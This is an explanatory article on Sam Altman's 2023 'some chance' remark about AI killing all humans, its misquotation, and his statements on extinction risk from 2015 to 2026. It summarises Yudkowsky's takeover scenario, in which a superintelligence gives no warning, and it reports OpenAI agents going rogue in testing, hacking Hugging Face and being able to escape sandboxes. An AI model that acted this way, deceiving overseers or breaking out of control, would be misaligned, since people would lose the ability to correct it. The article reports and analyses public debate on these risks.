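# Sam Altman's "some chance" remark about AI killing all humans

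## What Altman was asked and what he answered

In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, about a warning that artificial intelligence will likely kill all humans. Altman answered that there was "some chance of that", and that it was important to acknowledge it. Company heads seldom talk this way about what they are building, and people on opposing sides of the AI debate have since quoted the line. Most of Altman's full answer concerns how to deal with the danger.

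### The people and the setting

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to build general-purpose AI that benefits all of humanity, according to the host of Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). Its chatbot, ChatGPT, reached 100 million active users two months after launch. By the time of the interview, OpenAI also had a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and employees could earn. Altman told Fridman that the nonprofit still had voting control.

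getAbstract's *OpenAI CEO on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI* introduces Fridman as an MIT researcher. He hosts long interviews, many of them with people who work on AI. The warning Fridman raised came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve the problem. His 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

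The interview is Fridman's *Sam Altman* (2023), episode 367 of his podcast, which appeared on YouTube on 25 March 2023 and is well over two hours long. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply). Fridman says on the episode that the release was six days earlier, so they probably recorded the interview around 20 March.

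Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Altman told Fridman that he would not call a system a superintelligence unless it could add significantly to scientific knowledge, and that GPT-4 was definitely not even an AGI.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. OpenAI's main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two model outputs and further training pushes the model towards the kind of output they prefer. Altman had conceded a large part of Yudkowsky's worry about half an hour before Fridman brought it up. He had said that the method worked at the current scale, but that nobody had yet found a way to align a "super powerful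 system".

### The exchange

Just before the question, Altman was saying that AI could cure diseases, increase material wealth and make people happier. He apologised for sounding like a utopian "tech bro", then addressed the objection that nobody would have work. He said that people want status, drama and a feeling of being useful, and that they would find new ways to get these in a much richer world.

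Fridman replied that this good world is one in which AI is aligned with humans and does not try to get rid of them. He then brought up Yudkowsky, who, he said, "warns that AI will likely kill all humans". Fridman said that there are several versions of the case, and that one way to summarize them is that it is almost impossible to keep an AI aligned as it becomes superintelligent. He asked Altman to steelman the case (state it in its strongest form) and to say how far he disagreed with "that trajectory".

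The summary leaves out how failed alignment would lead to everyone's death. Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that a system better than people at everything would also be better at building AI, so each advance would help it make the next and it would gain an enormous technological lead. In his account, the system would give no warning if it were clever, and if its goals were not ones that people would recognise as good, nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

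Altman began by saying, "I think that there's some chance of that". In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he explains that he acknowledges it because people who do not talk about the danger, or do not treat it as potentially real, will not put enough effort into solving it. This is a reason to speak openly about the risk, but it does not help a listener judge how large the risk is. Altman gave no estimate and no argument for one.

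He said that solving it would take new techniques, which fits his earlier remarks about the limits of human feedback. He added that many predictions about AI had turned out wrong, both about what the systems would be able to do and about which parts of safety would be hard or easy. He concluded that the only way he knew to solve such a problem was "iterating our way through it", learning early, and limiting the number of situations in which people have one shot to get things right.

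This is the idea behind iterative deployment, in which OpenAI releases successive systems, learns from their faults and corrects them before stronger ones arrive. Earlier in the interview, Altman had said that outsiders find strengths and weaknesses in each new model that OpenAI could never have found internally, and that he wanted to make mistakes "while the stakes are low". In a previous conversation (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*), he had also argued that gradual release lets institutions and policy makers get used to the technology, while a sudden release of a very powerful AGI would not. Iteration cannot handle a one-shot situation, because a failure there leaves no second attempt, and critics doubt that Altman's method can eliminate all such situations.

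Altman never gave the steelman. He said that he could not pick out just one safety case, and recommended a blog post by Yudkowsky instead. He found some of Yudkowsky's work hard to follow or significantly flawed in its logic, but he praised this post as well reasoned and thoughtful, while disagreeing with a lot of it. A commenter under one listener's notes on the episode, *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, complained that Fridman's guests regularly ignore a request to steelman. The complaint is a little harsh here, since pointing to an opponent's best text is a fair way of presenting the opponent's view. Still, Altman did not explain in his own words why AI might kill everyone, or say which parts of Yudkowsky's argument he rejected.

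Altman said that much of the formative work on AI safety dates from before people believed in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), let alone language models, and had not been updated enough. He said theory had a real role, but there had to be a tight feedback loop with the technology as it developed. He also thought it was a very good time to "significantly ramp up technical alignment work".

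The published versions agree on the core words of the answer but differ in small details. The Singju Post prints a false start in which Altman says "we don't talk about it" twice, while New Atlas, in a news article, has the phrase once. Readers who need the exact wording can check the recording at about 54:50.

### The post Altman recommended

Altman did not name the blog post, but it is very probably Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published on 6 June 2022. The best evidence is Altman's tweet two days later, which linked to the post with the comment "Plenty I disagree with here, but important and well worth reading", according to upcarta, a site that collects public recommendations. He used nearly the same words in the interview, and the listener who took notes on the episode also guessed that he meant this post.

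*AGI Ruin* also fits Altman's description of a post on why Yudkowsky believed alignment was such a hard problem. It lists reasons why AGI will kill people and has a section on the technical difficulties of alignment. The April 2022 post fits less well because it announced a strategy for an institute that expected to fail. Identifying the post as *AGI Ruin* is still an inference from the tweet and Altman's description, and Yudkowsky has written much else.

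If the inference is right, Altman had known the argument in its bluntest form for nine months when Fridman asked about it. Altman evidently thought Yudkowsky's post good enough to recommend. It is an odd choice for the strongest statement of the case, because Yudkowsky himself introduces it as a poorly organised list of "individual rants", written after he had tried and failed several times to write something better.

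### What "that" refers to

"Kill all humans" is Fridman's phrase. Altman did not repeat it or mention death or extinction in his answer. He said there was some chance of "that", which could refer to any of several things in Fridman's question.

Altman may have meant that there is some chance of AI killing all humans, in which case he was talking directly about extinction risk, as distinct from lesser disasters. He may have meant that there is some chance Fridman's summary is right and superintelligent AI is almost impossible to keep aligned. Or he may have meant that there is some chance Yudkowsky's whole thesis is right, including its claim that building such systems would likely kill everyone. This last reading differs from the first because it gives some chance to the claim that extinction is likely, rather than to extinction itself.

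Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Altman gave none, so suppose purely for illustration that by "some chance" he meant 10%. If "that" is the outcome, extinction risk is 10% and the calculation is over. If "that" is Yudkowsky's thesis, the 10% is the credence Altman puts in the thesis, and the risk follows from a sum:

P(extinction) = P(thesis true) × P(extinction if true) + P(thesis false) × P(extinction if false)

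If the thesis, when true, implies a 95% chance of extinction, the first term is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5 percentage points. The second term depends on the risk if the thesis is false, which can't be derived from the 10%. The thesis could be false because AI is nearly harmless, or because AI is dangerous but less so than Yudkowsky thinks. If that risk is 2%, the second term adds 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8 points, for a total of 11.3%. If it is 30%, the second term adds 27 points, for a total of 36.5%, so a person can think Yudkowsky is probably wrong and still put the chance of extinction above one in three.

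If "that" refers to the near-impossibility of alignment, someone still has to build a superintelligence anyway, and the unaligned system has to kill everyone rather than do some smaller harm. If those chances are 60% and 80% (also invented figures), the same 10% contributes 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 4.8 percentage points, to the total risk. The total also has to include the chance that alignment is feasible but a careless developer fails at it.

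The rest of the answer does not settle what Altman meant. "Solving it" and the call for new techniques suit a technical problem, which suggests he meant alignment, but "potentially real" could describe any kind of danger. The notes on the episode paraphrase him as granting "some chance of no hope", which is closer to Yudkowsky's whole outlook than to a bare probability of death. Altman was speaking off the cuff and most likely did not separate these meanings. If he meant the outcome or the thesis, his answer implies a non-zero chance of extinction. If he meant alignment, it implies the same with the modest further assumption that somebody might build the system and that it might kill everyone. None of these readings implies a particular size of risk.

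For the same reason, the remark does not give Altman's p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such figures are hard to compare because people define the outcome and the period differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI researchers acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within the next decade, which is more definite than Altman's remark because he set no period.

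### Later in the same interview

A few minutes after the answer, Altman and Fridman discussed takeoff, AI's move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman thought the most likely good world was one in which takeoff starts soon and goes slowly, and said OpenAI made its decisions to push for that world. He was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs", which Fridman had just described as improvement that takes only days. Of the worries Altman named, this was by far the closest to Yudkowsky's scenario.

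At about 1:09 Fridman asked how AGI might go wrong. Altman said it was strange that people treated his admission of being a little afraid as a point against him. He said it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" and that he empathised with people who were a lot afraid. Fridman's clips channel, Lex Clips, later posted the passage as *Sam Altman* (2023), subtitled "Fear of AI is justified", a rather stronger claim than Altman made.

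Fridman then asked whether Altman would know when a system became superintelligent. Altman answered that his current worries were disinformation, economic shocks, or something else on a scale far beyond what anyone had prepared for. He said none of this requires superintelligence, or a deep alignment problem in which the machine wakes up and tries to deceive people, and he thought it got too little attention. He also expected many capable open-source models with few or no safety controls, and wanted people to start trying several remedies very soon, including regulation and AI-based detection.

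Altman was listing what troubled him at the time, a few days after GPT-4's release. Harms from existing systems can worry a person more in the short run than a larger harm from systems that do not exist yet, so the list does not retract his remark about extinction. But he did not name extinction when he was free to name any fear.

Altman returned to the speed of change near the end of the interview, in a passage that one viewer transcribed in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*. Silicon Valley Bank had just collapsed, and he saw this as a tiny preview of the shifts AGI would bring, because it showed how quickly the world changes and how little experts and leaders understand it. He was nervous about whether institutions could adapt in time, which was part of why OpenAI wanted to deploy its systems early, "while they're really weak".

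## How the remark has been quoted, and what each side takes from it

New Atlas' *Sam Altman asks*, published the day after the episode, was an admiring article and one of the earliest to quote the remark. The writer was thankful that OpenAI led the field and reprinted long stretches of the interview under short headings. The article includes almost all of Altman's answer, from "some chance of that" to his closing thoughts on alignment work, but omits Fridman's question and Altman's comments on Yudkowsky's blog post.

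The article replaces the question with a heading about the possibility that super-powerful AIs "might decide to kill us all". The heading makes "that" refer to this possibility, though the interview leaves its meaning open. Anyone who knows only the article will think Altman was answering a simple question about whether AI might kill everyone.

The article also quotes Altman as saying "we have new tools, we have no understanding". He almost certainly said "new understanding", because he was explaining why it was a good time to do more alignment work. The printed wording makes him seem to admit, in the middle of an answer about extinction, that OpenAI has no idea what it is doing.

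The writer's own, strange conclusion was that Altman was asking whether OpenAI had a duty to release GPT-4 without its safety restrictions, so that some early damage would shock the world into acting. The writer admitted that no single quotation made this clear. Altman had said only that OpenAI had talked about giving researchers the unrestricted model and might still do so, which is weak evidence for the theory.

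New Atlas' *The case for how and why AI might kill us all* followed within days, when Yudkowsky was himself a guest on Fridman's podcast. It sets out Yudkowsky's case at length and quotes the remark near the top as a sign that the people leading the race to superintelligence "no longer think he's a crank". The quotation ends with the point about not putting enough effort into solving the problem, so it includes Altman's reason for acknowledging the danger. It omits his call for new techniques and his observation that many predictions about AI had turned out wrong, which counts against confident forecasts like Yudkowsky's.

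The line about cranks is about half right. Altman had recommended Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, so his interest in these arguments was not new, but he was not a follower of Yudkowsky. In a 2023 interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, he called Yudkowsky "super smart" but also something of a "prophet of doom", and thought him too far from the details of the technology to know what to do.

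Altman's sentence about "iterating our way through it" appears much later in the same New Atlas article, in a passage about thousands of AI systems from competing companies, any one of which might go rogue. In the interview, "a problem like this" meant the danger Yudkowsky describes. In the article it seems to mean a market crowded with rival models, and the next paragraph gives Yudkowsky's view that even attempting this is close to suicide. Both quotations are accurate, but readers who stop early see only Altman's admission of the risk, and even those who read on see his plan applied to what looks like a different problem.

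### Other lines from the same interview

Futurism, another technology news site, covered the episode the same week but left out the remark. Its mocking piece is about Altman's complaint that people hold it against him that he is "a little bit afraid". The writer adds that Altman's concerns are primarily disinformation and economic shocks, not superintelligence. That matches his list of current worries, but a reader who doesn't know about the remark, or about his fear of fast takeoffs, would conclude that superintelligence didn't worry him much.

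In June 2023 Fortune published *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023), a list of fifteen Altman quotations. Shin took only one line from Altman's interview with Fridman, about disinformation and economic shocks, and put it under the claim that AI could destroy the economy. For extinction she used Altman's January 2023 statement that the bad case is "lights out" for everyone. Her headline describes a "descent into sleepless panic", but the list is not chronological, and it opens with a half-joking line from 2015 about the end of the world that is as bleak as anything that follows. The list is therefore poor evidence of a descent.

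### The lines that campaigners prefer

Several campaigners against superintelligence passed over the remark, even though in it an OpenAI chief executive concedes their main point. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, had eight from Altman in June 2026, dated February 2015 to October 2025, but not "some chance". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Altman as writing in 2015 that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

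The most likely explanation is that the other lines are stronger and easier to quote on their own. "Some chance of that" means nothing without the question, and is vague even with it. The need for context can't be the whole explanation, because ControlAI quotes a one-word answer, "Yes", with the question in brackets. But that question was whether Altman still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, and a yes to that is much more useful to a campaigner than "some chance".

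The Altman line that appears to have circulated most widely is a 2015 joke, not the "some chance" remark. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* calls the joke viral and complains that people share it without its context.

### How small changes alter the meaning

The 2015 joke exists in several versions. Tom's Guide has Altman saying that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". ControlAI and Shin both print it without "sort of", which suggests to the listener that the forecast isn't meant quite literally. Both keep the funny second half, about the great companies that people will build in the meantime.

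Combining the joke with the answer to Fridman would be a bigger mistake, because "probably, most likely" puts the chance of the world ending above 50%, while "some chance" could mean 1%. Shin keeps the two separate, but she introduces the joke with "once said" and no date, before a series of remarks from 2023, so a reader could easily take it for Altman's view that year.

Writers also tend to omit Altman's reasons for speaking. His "lights out" sentence contains an aside, "I think this is important to say", similar to the reason he gave Fridman two months later. Shin and ControlAI keep the aside. Weiss left it out when she quoted the line to Altman, as did the journalist Garrison Lovely in a compilation of technology executives' statements about the risk. Only Shin includes the next sentence, in which Altman said he was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term. Both New Atlas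 articles keep the reason he gave Fridman. Without it, the remark would read as an accidental admission, when Altman was deliberately arguing for discussing the danger.

Changing "some chance" to "will" alters the meaning more. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article from 2026, counts Altman among people who argue that superintelligence "will either annihilate" humanity or bring about an alternative. The article may be based on other statements. It would be wrong as a paraphrase of his answer to Fridman, because it excludes the middling outcomes that Altman spent much of the interview discussing. The article's subheading goes further and says Altman thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario. Nothing in the Fridman interview supports that, since Altman treats the danger there as a problem to solve.

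A retelling can also change the outcome while keeping the probability the same. Zhao (赵), in *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese account of Altman's October 2026 interview with Vanity Fair, has a headline about a non-zero risk of human extinction. In the body of the article, Altman says the chance that AI ends human civilisation is non-zero. People could survive the end of a civilisation, so the headline describes a worse event than the text does.

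### Insiders who find the danger credible

People draw quite different conclusions from Altman's warnings. New Atlas based its argument directly on Altman's remark to Fridman. Most of the others were responding to his warnings in general, so applying their views to this remark requires a small inference.

New Atlas and the treaty proposal take the warnings to show that people who know the technology find the danger credible. The proposal describes a broad consensus in the field and says the heads of the companies share it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) makes a similar point for a general audience. It grants that the fear may sound "nuts", then lists the insiders who share it, including Altman. It reports that he thinks AI will probably be great but that we must be careful not to destroy humanity, which is a fair summary of what he told Fridman.

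Others say the same of the companies as a whole, though their accounts are second-hand. ControlAI quotes Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that he had met nobody in the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2024 that the companies put the chance of losing control and facing extinction at perhaps 5 or 10%.

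The remark is weak evidence about the risk itself, because a listener has only Altman's word and his position to go on. The treaty proposal cites better evidence in the same passage, from a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. This is still opinion, but it comes from many people and includes numerical estimates. Altman's remark adds an example of someone with a great deal to gain from AI who did not dismiss the danger.

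### An admission by someone who keeps building

Other people take the remark as an admission against interest, which is more believable than a boast because it makes the speaker look bad. When Altman signed a May 2023 statement calling for extinction risk from AI to be treated as a global priority, Futurism mocked him because he was "probably doing more than anyone else alive to bring advanced AI into existence".

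ControlAI makes the same point by printing Altman's warnings close to a line of his from June 2025 that OpenAI is "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". It also quotes Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's safety team for four years. Adler says that the companies do not take safety seriously enough, even though their leaders understand that superintelligence "could literally cause the death of every human on Earth". In Adler's view, the leaders' understanding makes their conduct worse, which is a separate argument from whether it obliges them to stop.

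### Publicity or distraction

The opposite suspicion is that such warnings benefit the company. Weiss raised a version of this with Altman when she asked about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. She said a cynic could think that fear of the technology only draws in more investment. Altman had not backed the letter, but the same reasoning applies to his own warnings, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful.

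Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, reports another version without naming who holds it. On this view, chief executives like Altman talk about extinction to distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as fake news before an election.

This second charge, that Altman was trying to distract people, fits the Fridman interview badly. He complained there that disinformation and economic shocks got too little attention, and Futurism and Fortune then wrote about those worries and ignored the remark about extinction.

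Lovely's compilation counts against the investment theory, because the biggest sellers of AI mostly don't favor talk of doom, though they should if it helped sell AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Lovely also finds that Altman spoke less about extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. The evidence isn't decisive, because a young company in need of money could gain from a frightening reputation that an established one would rather avoid. Altman told Weiss that OpenAI had needed far more capital than it could raise as a nonprofit.

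People who read the remark as an admission and people who read it as publicity disagree mainly about how likely an executive who privately thought the risk negligible would be to concede it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive who takes the risk seriously would say "some chance" 80% of the time, and that a listener starts out 50% confident that Altman is sincere. If an insincere executive would say it only 20% of the time, because it embarrasses the company, the listener's confidence should rise to 80% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2)). If the insincere executive would say it 60% of the time, because the publicity is worth having, it should rise only to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). Both percentages are about Altman's sincerity, and he could be sincere but wrong about the risk.

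Kate Aronoff of The New Republic thinks the whole subject is a waste of attention. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026), she argues that it suits technology executives if the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Her objection holds even if Altman means every word, but it needs some qualification because he has often raised regulation himself. He told Weiss that he wanted the government to be able to audit large training runs, and an international body with the power to inspect labs. But Lovely records that he also lobbied in the European Union, threatened to pull out if the rules there became too heavy, and said in late 2023 that current models did not need heavy regulation. Warning about future systems does a company little harm if the rules for present ones stay light.

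In the Vanity Fair interview of October 2026, Altman was responding, according to Zhao, to the claim that talk of extinction is a marketing device or a way to keep out new competitors. He conceded that some people use the fear as an excuse to concentrate power, but said this does not mean the risk isn't real.

His logic is sound, since people can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. But the reply is less useful for judging Altman's own motives, because "some people" may or may not include him. He came closer to defending himself elsewhere in the interview, where Welch (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*, quotes him as saying that his statements have been "unbelievably consistent over the last decade". Lovely's compilation gives some reason to doubt that.

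## What Altman has said about the same risk, 2015 to 2026

Altman was already talking about AI ending the human race before OpenAI existed, so his claim of consistency can be checked against many statements. He was bluntest in 2015 and the first half of 2023. In 2024 and 2025 he talked mostly about other dangers, and in 2026 he returned to this one, often because an interviewer asked.

### The early warnings

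Altman joked about AI ending the world and producing great companies at an Airbnb technology conference in June 2015. Eleven years later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the line in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. Taken literally, it puts the risk higher than anything Altman has said since, but he was joking, so it is poor evidence of how likely he thought that outcome was.

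Altman had set out his serious view a few months earlier, in a blog post that Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business and technology site, dates to 25 February 2015. The post calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. "Probably" applies to the ranking, and the greatest threat can still be unlikely. Altman wrote that some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

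The post also explains how AI might kill people, which Altman did not do for Fridman eight years later. He writes that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, because it might not care about them and might pursue some other goal with resources that they need. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column about his warnings, quotes a bleaker passage, where he writes that if humans are no longer the fittest species, "we may go away".

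In January 2023, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman at a venture capital event about the best and worst cases for AI. He described the worst case as "lights out for all of us," most likely meaning that everyone dies. He did not say how likely it was.

On 16 May 2023, two months after the first Fridman interview, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. As Huxiu recounts, he proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licences. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to human existence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who was also testifying, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which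 could happen in many ways.

Two weeks later he signed the statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. No other statement with Altman's name on it is as clear about the outcome. But the wording isn't his own, and it gives no probability.

### Other worries, 2024 and 2025

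Fridman interviewed Altman again in March 2024 and asked whether he was afraid of losing control of an AGI. Altman said it was "not my top worry", though he had worried about it more at other times and might again, and he still thought people should work on it. He also called the idea of an AI escaping from its box a "theatrical risk", and complained that safety researchers had become so fixated on it that it pushed other serious risks out of the discussion.

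The comment about theatrical risk looks worse in hindsight, though what has happened since is far from extinction. Axios (2026) reports that by September 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The next month, according to Zhao, Altman said OpenAI had begun monitoring models for safety during training because they were clever enough to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and break into systems.

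In July 2025 the comedian Theo Von pressed Altman on whether AI development should slow down. Fortune (2025) describes him as agreeing with almost all of Von's doubts while offering a hopeful vision. Altman also compared AI development to the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask "what have we done?" He left the answer open, saying it might be great or bad.

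That October the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman on stage for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman said most thinking about AI danger focuses on either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately takes over. He found it scarier that models might take over by accident. If much of humanity talks to one model that keeps learning from the world, the model could slowly persuade everyone of something without intending to. People would lose control of their future in this scenario, but they would not necessarily die.

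### From "very low" to "unknown waters"

In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer found the request unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI. The passages it quotes from his post are about upheaval in society, not directly about extinction.

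Altman came closest to giving an estimate on Capitol Hill on 30 July, when a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked him for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He called the odds "very low" but refused to give a number or a range (*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). He said that anyone willing to name an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

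Refusing to give an exact figure is reasonable, since nothing like this has happened before, but it is odder to refuse a range, because "very low" is already a vague one. People can often tell that something is unlikely without being able to calculate the probability, and they can usually still say whether they mean less than one in ten or less than one in a thousand. That difference matters a great deal when the risk is that everyone dies.

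Three weeks later, Altman criticised his own industry on David Senra's podcast, released on Sunday 23 August, according to Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports his complaint that AI builders have spent years discussing extinction and lost jobs and have explained the benefits badly. He parodied their message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts".

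In one version of these remarks, Altman attacks talk of a 25% chance of destroying the world. Neither Free Press Journal nor SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) includes that figure, so it remains unconfirmed. It is plausible because both outlets connect his remarks with Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic, whose own estimate reportedly goes up to 25%. If Altman did mention the figure, he was objecting to someone else's estimate, not giving his own.

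SiliconANGLE reports that Altman told Senra he worried about AI escaping human control, but also about people so frightened by this that they would trade "a lot of liberty for safety" and leave the technology in a few hands.

By 2 September his tone had changed again. "I don't want to go too doomer here", he told Axios, and added that everything had gone quite well so far. But he also said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". That uncertainty makes it hard to know that the odds of disaster are very low. He said the Hugging Face breach alone was not his reason for caution, and pointed to the speed of progress.

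A week later, extinction was widely in the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic over a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10%, 20% or higher chance of catastrophe.

In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) asked Altman about the risk on 11 September for Fortune. He said that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would defy his investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop. According to accounts of the recorded conversation, he also called even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable and said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. So the 10%, like the 25%, comes from the public argument and is not Altman's p(doom). It is a limit on the risk he would accept, but no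 one can tell whether OpenAI is within that limit if the risk can't be estimated.

He then named two outcomes to avoid: loss of control to AI and the concentration of power in too few hands. Wallstreetcn, which publishes Zhao, called them two red lines in a headline. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he also said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

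### The two October interviews

Altman gave two long interviews that appeared within a day of each other and are easy to confuse. The first was with Politico's *Decoded*, on 4 October. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. His examples were hacks, scams and misuse. He would not "accept really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control. In Huxiu's edited Chinese version, he goes further and says that a devastating catastrophe must not happen even once.

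The second was with Vanity Fair, and "non-zero" almost certainly comes from there. Zhao attributes it to that magazine and, in the same article, reports Altman calling Elon Musk a bully. Welch and IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully' Who Only Respects People* (2026) both trace the remarks about Musk to Vanity Fair. Neither Forster nor Huxiu includes "non-zero" in reporting the Politico conversation. Zhao writes in Chinese, so the sentence around "non-zero", translated back into English, may differ slightly from what Altman said.

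In both interviews, Altman wants to avoid runaway AI and concentrated power, and he is willing to let some things go wrong. He told Vanity Fair that society would have to put up with fairly serious cybersecurity incidents from open-source models in exchange for freedom, and he compared AI to aviation, where planes still crash despite very strict regulation.

This overlap could produce a bad misquotation. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) is an accurate headline about hacks and scams. Combined with "non-zero", it would make Altman appear to ask the world to accept a risk of extinction, which he did not do in either interview. His statements in the two interviews do conflict if taken literally, because a person who accepts no catastrophic risk cannot accept a small one. He presumably meant risk above some level, but he did not say what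 level.

Later in the autumn he repeated both themes in milder form. He told John Collison, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, that his field had not explained well why "all of the potential downside" was worth it. In November, in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he described two bad outcomes. In one, people cede control of the future to far more capable systems, intentionally or accidentally. In the other, one person, company or country becomes much too powerful.

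### What changed

| Date | Altman's words | What would happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat" | Extinction | None; a ranking of threats |
| June 2015 | "probably, most likely, sort of" | End of the world | Over 50% if literal, but a joke |
| January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | Extinction, most naturally | None |
| March 2023 | "some chance of that" | Unclear | Above zero |
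| May 2023 | "a global priority" (signed statement) | Extinction | None |
| March 2024 | "not my top worry" | Loss of control of an AGI | None |
| July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | Low, with no number or range |
| October 2026 | "non-zero" | End of civilisation | Above zero |

Altman has never taken back the claim that the risk exists. In August he complained that the industry talks too much about extinction, but in the same conversation he granted that AI might escape human control.

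Altman has never given an estimate of the risk's size, so it is impossible to tell whether his estimate has changed. The change in wording from "some chance" to "very low" doesn't show that it fell, since he might have said "very low" in 2023 if Fridman had asked for a percentage. He does think that releasing a model has become more dangerous. In 2023 he wanted OpenAI to make its mistakes while the stakes were low. By Zhao's account, he told Vanity Fair that a year earlier it had been reasonable to release a somewhat unsafe model and expect nothing too bad to happen, but that this was no longer true.

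The causes Altman names have become more varied. In 2015 he named an indifferent machine with its own goals. By 2025 he was more interested in a model that influences everyone by accident, and in 2026 he paired loss of control with concentrated power. Neither of these would by itself mean extinction, since people could live on under machines they no longer control or under a dictator with the best AI. The danger of concentrated power also gives him an argument against some remedies for loss of control, because he thinks locking up the technology for safety would hand it to a few people.

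The biggest change is in emphasis. Platformer, though critical of Altman, says he has "consistently talked about the risks", while Lovely found that he spoke less about extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. Both are right, because Platformer's claim covers risk in general and Lovely's is about extinction. Platformer's examples are from 2015, 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 example, the Manhattan Project comparison, is not specifically about extinction. Altman said much less about extinction itself in those middle years.

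Lovely's commercial explanation fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. Altman discussed extinction with Fortune while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, a plan he called "ill-timed" given the safety concerns. A company in that position has a strong incentive to avoid the subject. Stronger models and a public panic more likely explain why he returned to it.

### Why the phrases sound so different

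Assume for now that all three phrases are about extinction. "Some chance" and "non-zero" both mean that its probability is greater than 0. "Very low" adds an upper limit, which Altman did not specify. If that limit is 1%, a probability of 0.5% fits all three phrases, and he could have held that view throughout without contradicting himself.

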